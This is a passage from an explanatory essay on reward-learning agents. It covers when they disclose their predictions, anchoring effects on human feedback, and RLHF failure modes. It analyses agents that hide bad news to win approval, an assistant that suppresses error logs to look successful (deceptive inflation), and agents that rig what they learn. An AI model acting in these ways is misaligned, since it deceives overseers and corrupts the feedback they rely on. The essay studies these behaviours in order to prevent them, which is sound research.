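Broader models and random labels make dangerous overconfidence less likely, but they do not restore the incentive in a robot that remains overconfident. Carey proposed handling shutdown with a small module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the calculation of expected reward. It proves that no single reward can secure every standard requirement for accepting human correction across a broad class of problems, and proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task.

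Carey and Everitt propose constraints instead. Their agent may pursue its task only if it obeys shutdown requests, if shutting it down never leaves the human worse off on average, and if the human is certain to request shutdown whenever she should, given what she knows. An agent can't meet the last constraint by withholding information that would make her stop it. Carey and Everitt suggest training agents to explain the consequences of their plans. But two of the three constraints refer to the human's true preferences, and a designer who could specify those could have the agent maximise them directly.

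A fixed rule could make the robot report its prediction and plausibility before any drastic action. The rule would need only the reward model's output, and it would work even when the robot gains nothing by reporting. An overconfident robot would still report "98 percent", but the manager would at least learn that the robot was about to empty the cupboard.

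## How seeing a prediction changes the human's answer

The fourth premise is that people answer more accurately once they have seen the agent's prediction and its plausibility. A few small robotics experiments have had encouraging results. Studies of ratings and data labelling are less encouraging, because people tend to repeat a guess they have just been shown.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

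*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that puts away dishes. It learns its user's preferences by showing her two ways of doing the job and asking which she likes better. After a few answers, it has learned that she wants the dishes stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them.

The robot asks an *informative* question to learn as much as possible. It might show the human one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot learns a lot about height from her choice, but she will probably conclude that it still hasn't understood about stacking. The robot asks a *revealing* question to show what it has learned. In this case, both movements might stack the dishes, but one starts low and ends high, while the other starts high and ends low. She can see that only the height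 is in doubt, but the robot learns nothing from her answer because the two movements have the same average height.

To pick revealing questions, the robot needs a model of what the user will infer from them. Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's learning in a list, z\*. For each feature of the task, z\* gives the average value in the movements the robot would now choose, and how much that value varies. In their example, the distance from the stack has an average of 0 and doesn't vary, while height has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The model assumes that the user expects the options in a question Q to look like what the robot has learned:

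Weight of Q = exp( −‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z\*‖² )

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features across the options shown. Two movements that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, match z\* exactly, so the weight is 1. If one of them leaves the dishes at a distance of 1 from the stack, the average and the standard deviation of that distance both rise to 0.5, and the weight falls to about 0.61. The weights of the last few questions, combined with the user's starting beliefs, give the probability she assigns to what the robot has really learned. The robot then asks the question with the highest score:

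Score = information gain + λ × user's probability for what the robot has really learned

The information gain is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about her preferences. The robot asks purely informative questions when λ is 0 and purely revealing ones when λ is very large. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ at 1.

If the user's preferences are fixed and her answers consistent, the robot's questions provably shift towards ones that only reveal its predictions, because it has less left to learn. An agent that disclosed its predictions only to get better answers would disclose less as it learned, because it would have less reason to. The dish robot keeps revealing its predictions because its designers added a term that rewards it for this.

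People do pick up what such questions reveal. In an online survey, 50 participants watched a robot arm ask revealing questions, three at a time, and judged which of three preferences it had learned. They rated it as less sure of the preferences it was in fact unsure about. Habibian and colleagues also ran simulations in which users learned no more about the robot from purely informative questions than from random ones. When the combined score was used to choose questions, both the user and the robot learned well. The simulated users drew their inferences with the same model the robot used to choose its questions, so the simulations are weak evidence of whether real users would understand.

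Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions from a robot that used the combined score and eight from a purely informative one. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing of what the robot had learned, but their ratings of the two robots' final behaviour did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). With ten participants, the study detected neither harm to the robot from revealing its learning nor the benefit that the fourth premise requires.

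The benefits were clearer for the users. With ten new participants, the experimenters secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After answering twelve questions from the combined robot, participants recognised that it had learned their other two preferences but not the cup. After teaching the informative robot, they were undecided about whether it had learned any of the three. In a second task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six with the combined robot, but with the informative one they answered all twelve and never felt confident enough to deploy it. Saving six answers benefits any agent whose objective penalises queries, even if the answers are no better, but the saving only arises where the human decides when the questions end.

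### Telling the human what is in doubt

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested the premise more directly. Their robot carries a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. It first learns from demonstrations by a human who can't attend to everything at once. If the demonstrations keep well clear of the laptop but are careless about the person, the robot may mistake the carelessness for a preference.

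The robot identifies which features the demonstrations covered well, which they covered poorly and which don't matter. It discards whatever the demonstrations seemed to imply about the poorly covered features, so that its beliefs about them start out open and its questions concentrate on them. Merker and colleagues call these starting beliefs the informed prior. Before asking its questions, the robot also tells the human what it is uncertain about, for instance the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on that when comparing the two movements.

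In simulation, the robot gained up to 30.8 percent over standard active learning by using the informed prior alone, without explanations. That maximum came from a single setting, after four questions with two features poorly covered. Averaged over all 20 settings, the gain was 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. Explanations had mixed results. When only one feature was in doubt, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. A simulated human who considers only the distance from the laptop reveals nothing about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright.

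Real people did better with the explanations. Twelve participants each tried an ordinary and an informed prior, both with and without an explanation, and answered ten questions on each of two tasks in all four conditions. The experimenters had told them what the robot should prioritise, and scored the movements the robot rated highest against that known reward. The informed prior and the explanation each raised the score (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when the other was present (p = 0.002). On its own, the explanation helped about as much as the informed prior. It also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants still showed no significant preference for the explanation. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

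This is the best support for the fourth premise among these experiments, because the robot learned more from people who knew what it was uncertain about. However, the sample is small, and the experimenters gave the robot a correct diagnosis of its uncertainty, so it never directed anyone's attention to the wrong feature. The robot also disclosed only what it was uncertain about, not which movement it expected people to prefer.

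Merker and colleagues' robot models how its explanation affects the answer, since it assumes that the human will ignore every feature it hasn't named. A robot with such a model could compare the value of asking with and without an explanation, and might find explanations worthwhile only for the first few questions. This robot never makes that comparison, and the experimenters decided in each condition whether it would explain itself.

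### Explaining the learned reward

An agent can also disclose the prediction itself. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned from recordings of drivers who stop for pedestrians walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog on its own, so they fit a reward for stopping for people with dogs and a reward for stopping for people or dogs equally well. A car that wrongly learns the first may run over a stray dog.

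The human picks a situation and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car shows the reward it predicts and how much each feature contributes to it. The human then accepts or rejects the explanation. If she rejects it, the car shows explanations from two other reward functions that fit the recordings, and she picks the one closer to what she meant. The car updates its reward model and tries again.

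In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between two randomly generated explanations halves the set of candidate rewards on average. The number of comparisons needed to remove a share x of the candidates is

n = log₂( 1 / (1 − x) )

Removing 90 percent of the candidate reward functions takes about 3.3 comparisons and removing 99 percent takes about 6.6, so seven answers are enough to rule out nearly all of them. Further demonstrations may not help. In a test of the standard method that Mahmud and colleagues used for such rewards, accuracy stopped improving after 128 demonstrations because the additional demonstrations contained no new kinds of situation. In all five of their simulated tasks, feedback on explanations improved the agent's predictions of the user's preferences in unfamiliar situations.

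No humans took part in these tests, and the method assumes that feedback on the explanations is accurate. The simulations therefore measure how useful an explanation is when it cannot sway the judge.

The designers also built in the disclosure. The car explains its reward because the procedure includes a verification step, the dish robot reveals its learning because of the λ term, and the coffee robot states its doubt because the experimenters wrote that sentence. These systems are evidence that disclosure can be useful, but they don't show whether an agent that only maximised the human reward would choose to disclose anything.

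### When the human repeats the guess

Anchoring is the tendency to give a judgement too close to a number one has just seen. In the classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, although they knew the number was random.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, closely resemble reward-learning agents. They predict how a user will rate something, often show her the prediction, and then learn from the rating she gives. In a 2003 study, Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When they saw a prediction deliberately set one point above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to move in that direction.

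Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), tested whether this also happens with something people have only just seen. In one of their three experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a comedy that was new to them. Most were given a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Some heard the number stated firmly, while others were told that it was tentative because the system was at an early stage. Across the three experiments, the predictions significantly influenced people's ratings, and the effect was roughly continuous over a range of distortions to the predictions. The researchers could also separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of how reliable the system seemed.

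In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The interface presented these labels as plain suggestions, as suggestions from an AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

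A majority of unaided annotators chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the presentation. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. All five unaided annotators agreed on 8 percent of the suggested labels, compared with 38 percent when the interface had highlighted them in advance. The number of excerpts labeled as describing people who based their vaccination decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 with the suggestions. Annotators who saw the suggestions generally felt more confident, but they did not save time.

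The task is subjective, so nobody can say for certain that the unaided labels were better. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice things they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, this is a problem for an agent trying to learn what people think, because its score can rise without any change in the model.

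The cupboard example shows how much repetition the robot can tolerate. The manager's answer is worth 1.8 to the robot if it says nothing beforehand, and 5.3 if it discloses and she then looks at the folders. Now suppose the robot tells her "you will approve". With probability a she just agrees, and otherwise she looks and answers as before. When she just agrees, the robot clears the cupboard on the strength of its own guess, which is worth −2 on average. The value of disclosure is then

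(1 − a) × 5.3 + a × (−2) = 5.3 − 7.3a

This falls below 1.8 once a exceeds about 0.48. A robot that wants the best outcome for the manager should therefore hide its guess if she would simply agree with it more than about half the time. When a is above 0.73, her answer has no value and the robot does better by ignoring it.

The labelling experiment gives a rough estimate of a. If the majority either accepts a suggested label outright or decides as it would have unaided, then 0.40 + 0.60a must be between 0.81 and 0.87, which puts a between about 0.68 and 0.78. For a single person, a is probably lower, because a majority vote exaggerates a shift among its members and some annotators may have had good reasons to change their minds. Paid strangers may also be easier to sway than a manager who knows her own files. Still, a does not seem to be safely far from 0.48.

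The limit also depends on what the robot would do without an answer. At a probability of 0.6 it would leave the cupboard alone, so an empty "yes" leads it to take a bad gamble. An empty "yes" changes nothing at 0.8, because the robot would clear the cupboard anyway. In that case disclosure is worth 3.4 × (1 − a), compared with 0.4 for silence, so disclosure is better until a reaches about 0.88. Anchoring does the most damage when the robot says "you will probably approve" about a plan that is too risky to carry out on that prediction alone.

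A robot that doesn't account for anchoring will overestimate the value of disclosing its guess. When a = 0.6, it expects 5.3 from disclosure but gets 0.9, less than the 1.8 it would have got by staying silent. It also becomes too confident after a "yes", because it counts its own guess a second time as though it were independent evidence. It puts the probability that the papers are rubbish at 0.97, when the true figure is 0.70.

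### Keeping the guess out of the answer

One remedy is for the robot to state its doubt without its guess. It tells the manager that it is unsure about the blue folders and asks her to look at them, so she has no prediction of her approval to agree with. If looking at the folders is what makes her more accurate, this captures the full 5.3. Merker and colleagues' robot did much the same, and the twelve participants' answers became more useful to it.

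Expressing a doubt can also sway the manager's answer. She may say no just to be safe when she hears that the robot is worried about the folders. If she does this with probability b, her answer is worth 5.3 × (1 − b), which stays above 1.8 until b reaches about 0.66. The robot can tolerate more of this than of empty agreement, because a needless "no" only leaves the cupboard as it was.

A more serious drawback is that the manager can't correct a guess she never hears. In one version of Mahmud and colleagues' system, the explanation showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not in which direction. Feedback on these explanations taught the agent that lava mattered, but not whether it was good or bad. The remedy also fails with an overconfident robot. If the robot puts the chance that the cupboard holds rubbish at 0.98, it has little doubt to report, even though the manager needs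 to hear its guess.

The robot can let the user correct a prediction without revealing it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), an agent makes up short sequences of behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Some of the sequences are those the reward model rates highest, so that the user can catch its errors. Others are those it rates lowest, those with uncertain predictions, or those unlike its earlier data. The user judges the behaviour without being told the predicted score. In a simulated navigation task, the agent learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered one after deployment, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75 percent of the time. The users were simulated and would not have been anchored by a score, so the experiments didn't test whether hiding it helps.

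Changing how the guess is displayed may reduce its influence. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, another study by Adomavicius and colleagues, found that graphical displays of a predicted rating biased people less than numbers did, though no display removed the bias completely. Schroeder and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the model's confidence or several alternatives. The self-driving car already does something like this after a rejection, when it offers two explanations and asks which is closer.

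The other main remedy is to show the guess only after the human has answered. The manager glances in and gives her own opinion. The robot then tells her what it had expected and why, and she answers again. If her second answer merely repeats the robot's guess, the robot still has her first. The values below exclude query costs and assume that the robot knows *a* and that the errors in her two answers are unrelated.

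| Probability a that she just agrees | Guess before her only answer | Guess between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

If the agent reveals its guess between the manager's first and second answers, the value never falls below the 1.8 obtained when it stays silent, as Blackwell's result implies. But a second answer takes more of the manager's time. With a at 0.6, it adds about 0.8 to the value of the first, so it is worth requesting only if her extra time is worth less than that. She may also take less care over her first answer if she knows she can revise it, or refuse to change it once she has committed herself. The television experiment doesn't show how people would behave here, because all the participants heard the system's prediction before giving their rating, even those who heard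 it only after watching the show.

The robot could also combine the two remedies by stating its doubt, waiting for the manager's answer and only then giving its guess. The guess could then no longer distort her first answer, but the robot would have little reason to give it. Once she has looked at the folders and answered, even a perfect second answer would add only 0.7. If a second answer carries a penalty of 1, the robot has no incentive to reveal its guess.

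## Agents rewarded for what the human says

The argument for disclosure depends on the agent maximising the human reward, but rewarding an agent for what people say about its work is much easier. Suppose the office robot now scores 1 point if the manager calls its plan good and 0 otherwise, regardless of what is in the cupboard. It has the same information as before, but now has a reason to share it only if doing so makes the manager more likely to call the plan good.

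### Good news and bad news

Suppose the robot has looked through the cupboard and knows whether anybody needs the papers. As before, the manager judges plan A (clearing the cupboard) correctly 70 percent of the time if the robot says nothing, and 95 percent of the time if it tells her what it found and she checks the blue folders. Her chance of calling the plan good is then:

| What the robot knows | Robot stays silent | Robot discloses |
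|---|---|---|
| Plan A is good | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Plan A is bad | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Disclosure raises the robot's expected score by 0.25 if the plan is good and lowers it by 0.25 if the plan is bad. The robot therefore reveals good news and hides bad news, which is called selective disclosure and never requires it to say anything false. If leaving the cupboard alone earns no points, the robot also has an incentive to propose the bad plan, because a 30 percent chance of a point is better than none.

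If the manager doesn't realise what the robot is doing, she approves 95 percent of the good plans and 30 percent of the bad ones. When the papers are rubbish six times out of ten, this is worth 0.57 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 3.3 to her. That is more than the 1.8 she would get if the robot never told her anything, but less than the 5.3 she would get if it always did. She wrongly empties six times as many cupboards as she would under full disclosure, and the robot's average score rises from 0.59 to 0.69.

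The robot may also be unsure. If it gives the plan a probability p of being good, its expected score is

Silent: 0.30 + 0.40p

Disclosing: 0.05 + 0.90p

Disclosure scores higher than silence for this robot when p is above 0.5. At 0.6, it points out the folders, as a robot that maximised the human reward would. At 0.4, it keeps quiet because silence scores 0.46 and disclosure 0.41, although disclosure would be worth 3.2 to the manager. She could therefore see it volunteer doubts about many promising plans and wrongly conclude that it would do the same for a poor one.

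### When silence counts as bad news

A manager who understands the robot's incentives can learn from its silence. If the papers were rubbish, the robot would have shown her, so its silence suggests that somebody needs them. She can also make disclosure slightly better for the robot by refusing every plan that comes without an explanation. Hiding bad news then earns the robot nothing, while disclosing it still earns 0.05, because she misreads the folders one time in twenty.

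The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument, known as *unravelling*, in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the robot can either prove the quality or say nothing. If every robot stayed silent, the manager would assume the average, 3, so robots with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving it. The average among the silent robots would then fall to 2, so a robot with a 3 would prove it too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and a robot with a 2 would do the same. Only robots with a 1 would stay silent, so the manager could infer that any plan without proof has a quality of 1.

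This requires that the manager can check what the robot shows her and that disclosure reduces the robot's reward very little. If proving the quality reduced the reward by 0.6, the robot would not disclose a quality of 2, because it would gain only 0.5 over the assumed 1.5.

The manager must also know that the robot has something to disclose. Suppose the robot has looked inside only 20 cupboards out of 100 and can't prove that it hasn't looked inside the others. Of the 80 unopened cupboards, 48 hold rubbish and 32 hold papers that somebody needs. Of the 20 it has opened, it reports the 12 with rubbish and says nothing about the other 8. The manager therefore gets 88 proposals with no report of what is inside, and 48 of them are good. If a look from the doorway is also encouraging, the chance that the plan is good is about 74 percent, above the two thirds at which clearing breaks even. She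 should say yes even though she knows that the robot hides bad news, so hiding it still works 30 percent of the time. This condition is a serious problem for reward-learning agents, which are uncertain by design and often stay silent because they have nothing to disclose.

Finally, the manager must know how the robot behaves. In a related result, *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that if the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences, the policy looks exactly as good to her on average as it is. She could judge it correctly without observing anything, by working out what it would achieve. The paper calls this case unrealistic. People who rate an agent during training are also judging behaviour that their ratings will later change.

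### Claims that nobody can check

The manager can't check the robot's statement that it expects a 7 out of 10 and is 60 percent sure, the way she can inspect a blue folder. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that can't be checked and has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two parties' interests differ, the informed one can at best convey roughly where the truth lies, and that the message becomes vaguer as their interests move further apart.

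In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the listener tries to match it. Suppose the robot wants the manager to record a score exactly 0.1 above the true one. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the score is above or below 0.3. She then records the middle of the range it reports, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A robot whose true score is 0.3 wants her to record 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If it tried to be more precise, it would gain by exaggerating, and she would stop believing it. Once the robot wants 0.25 or more above the truth, it can't tell her anything useful.

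A robot that maximises the verdict would say "I expect a 9" every time, whatever it expected, if that brought better verdicts than "I expect a 4". A manager who understood this would ignore the number and any plausibility the robot attached to it. Unravelling can therefore lead the robot to reveal the evidence behind a prediction, such as the folders, but it can't make the prediction itself credible.

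### Agents that can steer what they learn

The robot in these examples has a fixed objective, but other agents are still learning what to maximise while they act, and a human's answer determines what that is. Such an agent may have an incentive to choose questions and statements that lead the human to give it a reward that is easy to obtain.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker is the easier way to earn reward, worth 10 against 1 for being a doctor, and the child adopts whichever career the first parent they ask names. A learning process, in this paper, is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of behaviour can change the reward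 function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the answers only tell the agent about a fact that was already settled:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The sum is over the worlds the agent might be in. The agent's actions can change which world it believes it is in, but not which reward function belongs to each world.

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the process, since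 the answer depends on whom the child asks whenever the parents disagree.

Unriggability alone is weak protection. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin flip. It is rewarded if its side wins, but before the flip it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. Whichever it chooses, there is a 50 percent chance that the reward will be for a white win and a 50 percent chance that it will be for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

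Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It received 9.5, but going straight for the money would have given it 9.9 by the banker standard. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent could predict that too, but it asked neither because its rule gave it a higher reward if it didn't hear the answer. Without an answer, the rule assigned each career a probability of one half, so the agent took the money and its calculated reward was 4.9. By the doctor standard, which both parents would have given it, its reward was −0.1 when it could have been 0.9.

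*Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier informal post, calls riggable processes "biased". In a comment on the post, a reader gives the example of an agent deciding whether to give a person heroin or ask first. Its designers have made asking worth more than giving it under every reward function. If the agent gives the heroin, it sees the person look ecstatic and learns that giving is worth 5 and asking 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns that giving is worth −1 and asking 1. The agent foresees both outcomes, compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, and gives the heroin without asking. The reader suggests that the agent should choose by its current estimate of the reward and update only afterwards. The reply is that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has already done.

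A riggable process can also reward an agent for revealing information it should withhold. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm with an incentive to tell a user a secret password while supposedly asking for it, because the algorithm benefits when the user enters the password correctly.

### Fixing the reward in advance

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some standard way. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever was written there an hour ago, it can't change the function. If it must maximise whatever will be there in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but the note would tell it nothing about the reward.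 Defining the reward this way makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid experiments, an agent that maximised what the mother would have said went straight for the money or the stethoscope whenever it already knew her answer.

The choice of standard behaviour affects whether the robot has a reason to hide what it knows. If its reward were what the manager would have said had it kept quiet, the reward would include all the mistakes she makes when judging from the doorway. The designers could instead use what she would have said if the robot had shown her everything relevant. A robot that knows plan A is bad would then expect a reward of 0.05 whether or not it mentions the folders, so it would gain nothing by hiding them.

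The drawback is that designers have to define "everything relevant" beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues concede that an uninfluenceable process requires many rigorous definitions, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct the learning process later would therefore have to give up some of this protection.

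### When the human sees only part of what happened

The cupboard example took the manager's chances of answering correctly as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* derives a person's mistakes from what she can see. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour, in cases where the agent sees everything but the human sees only part of what happens. She judges the agent's behaviour by what she believes happened, based on what she observed. Standard RLHF treats her judgement as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to behave in ways that look good to her.

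The difference between how good behaviour looks and how good it is can go either way:

Looks = is + overestimation − underestimation

An agent that has learned to look good can go wrong in two ways, which the paper defines by comparing the agent with the policy that is actually best. In *deceptive inflation*, the human overestimates the agent more than she would overestimate the best policy, and the agent looks better than that policy. In *overjustification*, she underestimates the agent less than she would underestimate the best policy, but the agent achieves less. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

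The paper proves that if each situation always looks the same to the human, an agent that looks better than the best policy but achieves less must lead the human to overestimate its reward more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy does. This follows because the reward a policy appears to earn equals its actual reward plus the human's overestimation minus their underestimation.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it by suppressing error messages. The user sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. The table gives the results for two combinations of how likely the installation is to succeed and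 how strongly the user suspects a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the drivers | Worth (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Looks like | Worth (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best, worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If the assistant hides errors, a failure is worth −5 in total, counting the drivers. But the user sees only a log with no mention of CUDA. She gives equal weight to the possibilities that the assistant never tried to install it, worth 1, and that it failed and hid the failure, worth −5, so she values the result at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, and RLHF trains the assistant to do it, which is deceptive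 inflation. To prevent this, the user's suspicion that such a log hides a failure would have to exceed five sixths.

That much suspicion is harmful in the second case, where the installation will probably fail and the assistant should stop after the drivers. Stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure, and the user is 90 percent sure that such a log hides a failure. The assistant therefore attempts the installation openly, losing 3.5 on average to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which can happen when the user treats silence as a sign of failure even though it often has an innocent explanation.

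The agent can have an incentive to hide or reveal things it didn't cause. In another example from the paper, an episode starts well or badly by chance. The agent can skip a valuable step after a bad start because taking it would reveal the bad start, and it may take a harmful step after a good start to show the human that the episode started well.

None of this requires the agent to understand the user. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of the definition. An agent can meet it if trial and error leads to behaviour that gives people false beliefs and earns approval for it. His example of overjustification is a child who, while cleaning the house, keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents will see it. Filan compared this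 to costly signalling in economics, where people accept a loss to prove something about themselves. Emmons answered that here the loss falls on the human, while the agent gets the approval. Filan also saw a benefit in overjustification, because a designer worried about what an agent is doing might willingly give up some performance to stay informed.

### Crediting feedback to what the human believed

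The training procedure could interpret the user's feedback correctly if it were given her beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tests this on four small cases in which standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy. With the simulated user's true beliefs, the procedure found the best policy in three of them, although the authors attribute one of the three to luck.

The remaining failure was the first case in the table, where the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the user's feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, the procedure could value success with suppression 100 higher and success without suppression 100 lower, and still fit her feedback just as well. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors every time. The paper calls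 this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity* and proves that when there is none, small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what she values.

People don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, meaning broad properties of what happened that matter to the person. In one experiment they recall, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched the video sometimes praised the hand for merely being in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If the training procedure took into account that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp, it could infer from their praise that they like grasping.

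In the same way, a manager who says "good" after the robot has thrown out someone's papers without her knowledge is approving the removal of rubbish. A robot that interpreted her answer this way would gain nothing by hiding what it had done. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across everything she observes are varied enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. The robot doesn't need an exact model of her beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their paper is purely theoretical.

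### An agent that models its evaluator

*Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, another informal post, builds a similar idea into the agent. An evaluator sees the same actions and observations as the agent and enters rewards. The agent assumes that she started with some beliefs about the state of the world, updates them correctly on what she sees, and gives rewards according to how much she values the state she believes the world is in. It doesn't know her starting beliefs or her values, and it uses her rewards only as evidence about both. Its objective is the value, by her standards, of the states that actually occur.

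The post conjectures that this agent would not try to deceive its evaluator, because deception would not improve the true state and would make her rewards less informative. The cleaning robot leaves a mess in plain view for the same reasons.

An example from the discussion of the post shows how deception could arise even when the evaluator sees everything the agent sees. The best state is worth 10 per step, and another state that looks identical is worth −1. One of the agent's actions can lead to the second state, but the evaluator is fairly sure that this action does nothing. If the agent took it, she would think there was an 80% chance they had reached the best state, and would value each step at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. An agent that maximised the rewards she gave would have an incentive to take this action, but the proposed agent would not, because it counts the second state's actual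 value of −1.

One commenter objected that the proposal gives the evaluator a reason to deceive the agent. The agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about the world, which may differ from hers. If she trusts her own beliefs more, she does better by entering whatever rewards will push the agent towards the policy she prefers. The agent would take those rewards as honest reports and learn the wrong values. The post's author agreed but thought a human evaluator would be wise to report honestly rather than assume she knows something the agent doesn't.

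That advice is reasonable if the agent's beliefs are more accurate than hers. But a manager dealing with the robot that is 98 percent sure about every cupboard knows something it doesn't, and she might well exaggerate her displeasure to correct it. Another commenter doubted that people could agree, even informally, on what it means to deceive a less capable evaluator. Without such agreement, it is hard to tell whether the conjecture is true.

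Even if the claim is true, it does not guarantee disclosure. In the example with the look-alike state, the agent is almost certain of what the evaluator values, so it has little to learn from her rewards. It does not exploit her mistake about what its action does, but it has no incentive to correct that mistake either.

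## Agents that share the human's goal and still withhold

An agent that scores points for the manager's approval hides bad news because the news would lower its score. An agent that maximises the same reward as the manager has no such incentive. Researchers have studied such agents in games where the human and the agent share a single reward. The agents learn from the human and seek information from her without being programmed to, but they can also sometimes serve her best by hiding something.

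### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a human and an agent who share one reward function, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early version, the CIRL game that Carey later used for his example of the sign error. At each step, both players earn

Reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

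where s is the current situation, a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Chance picks θ at the start and shows it only to the human. The robot knows how likely each θ was. Both players see the situation and each other's actions.

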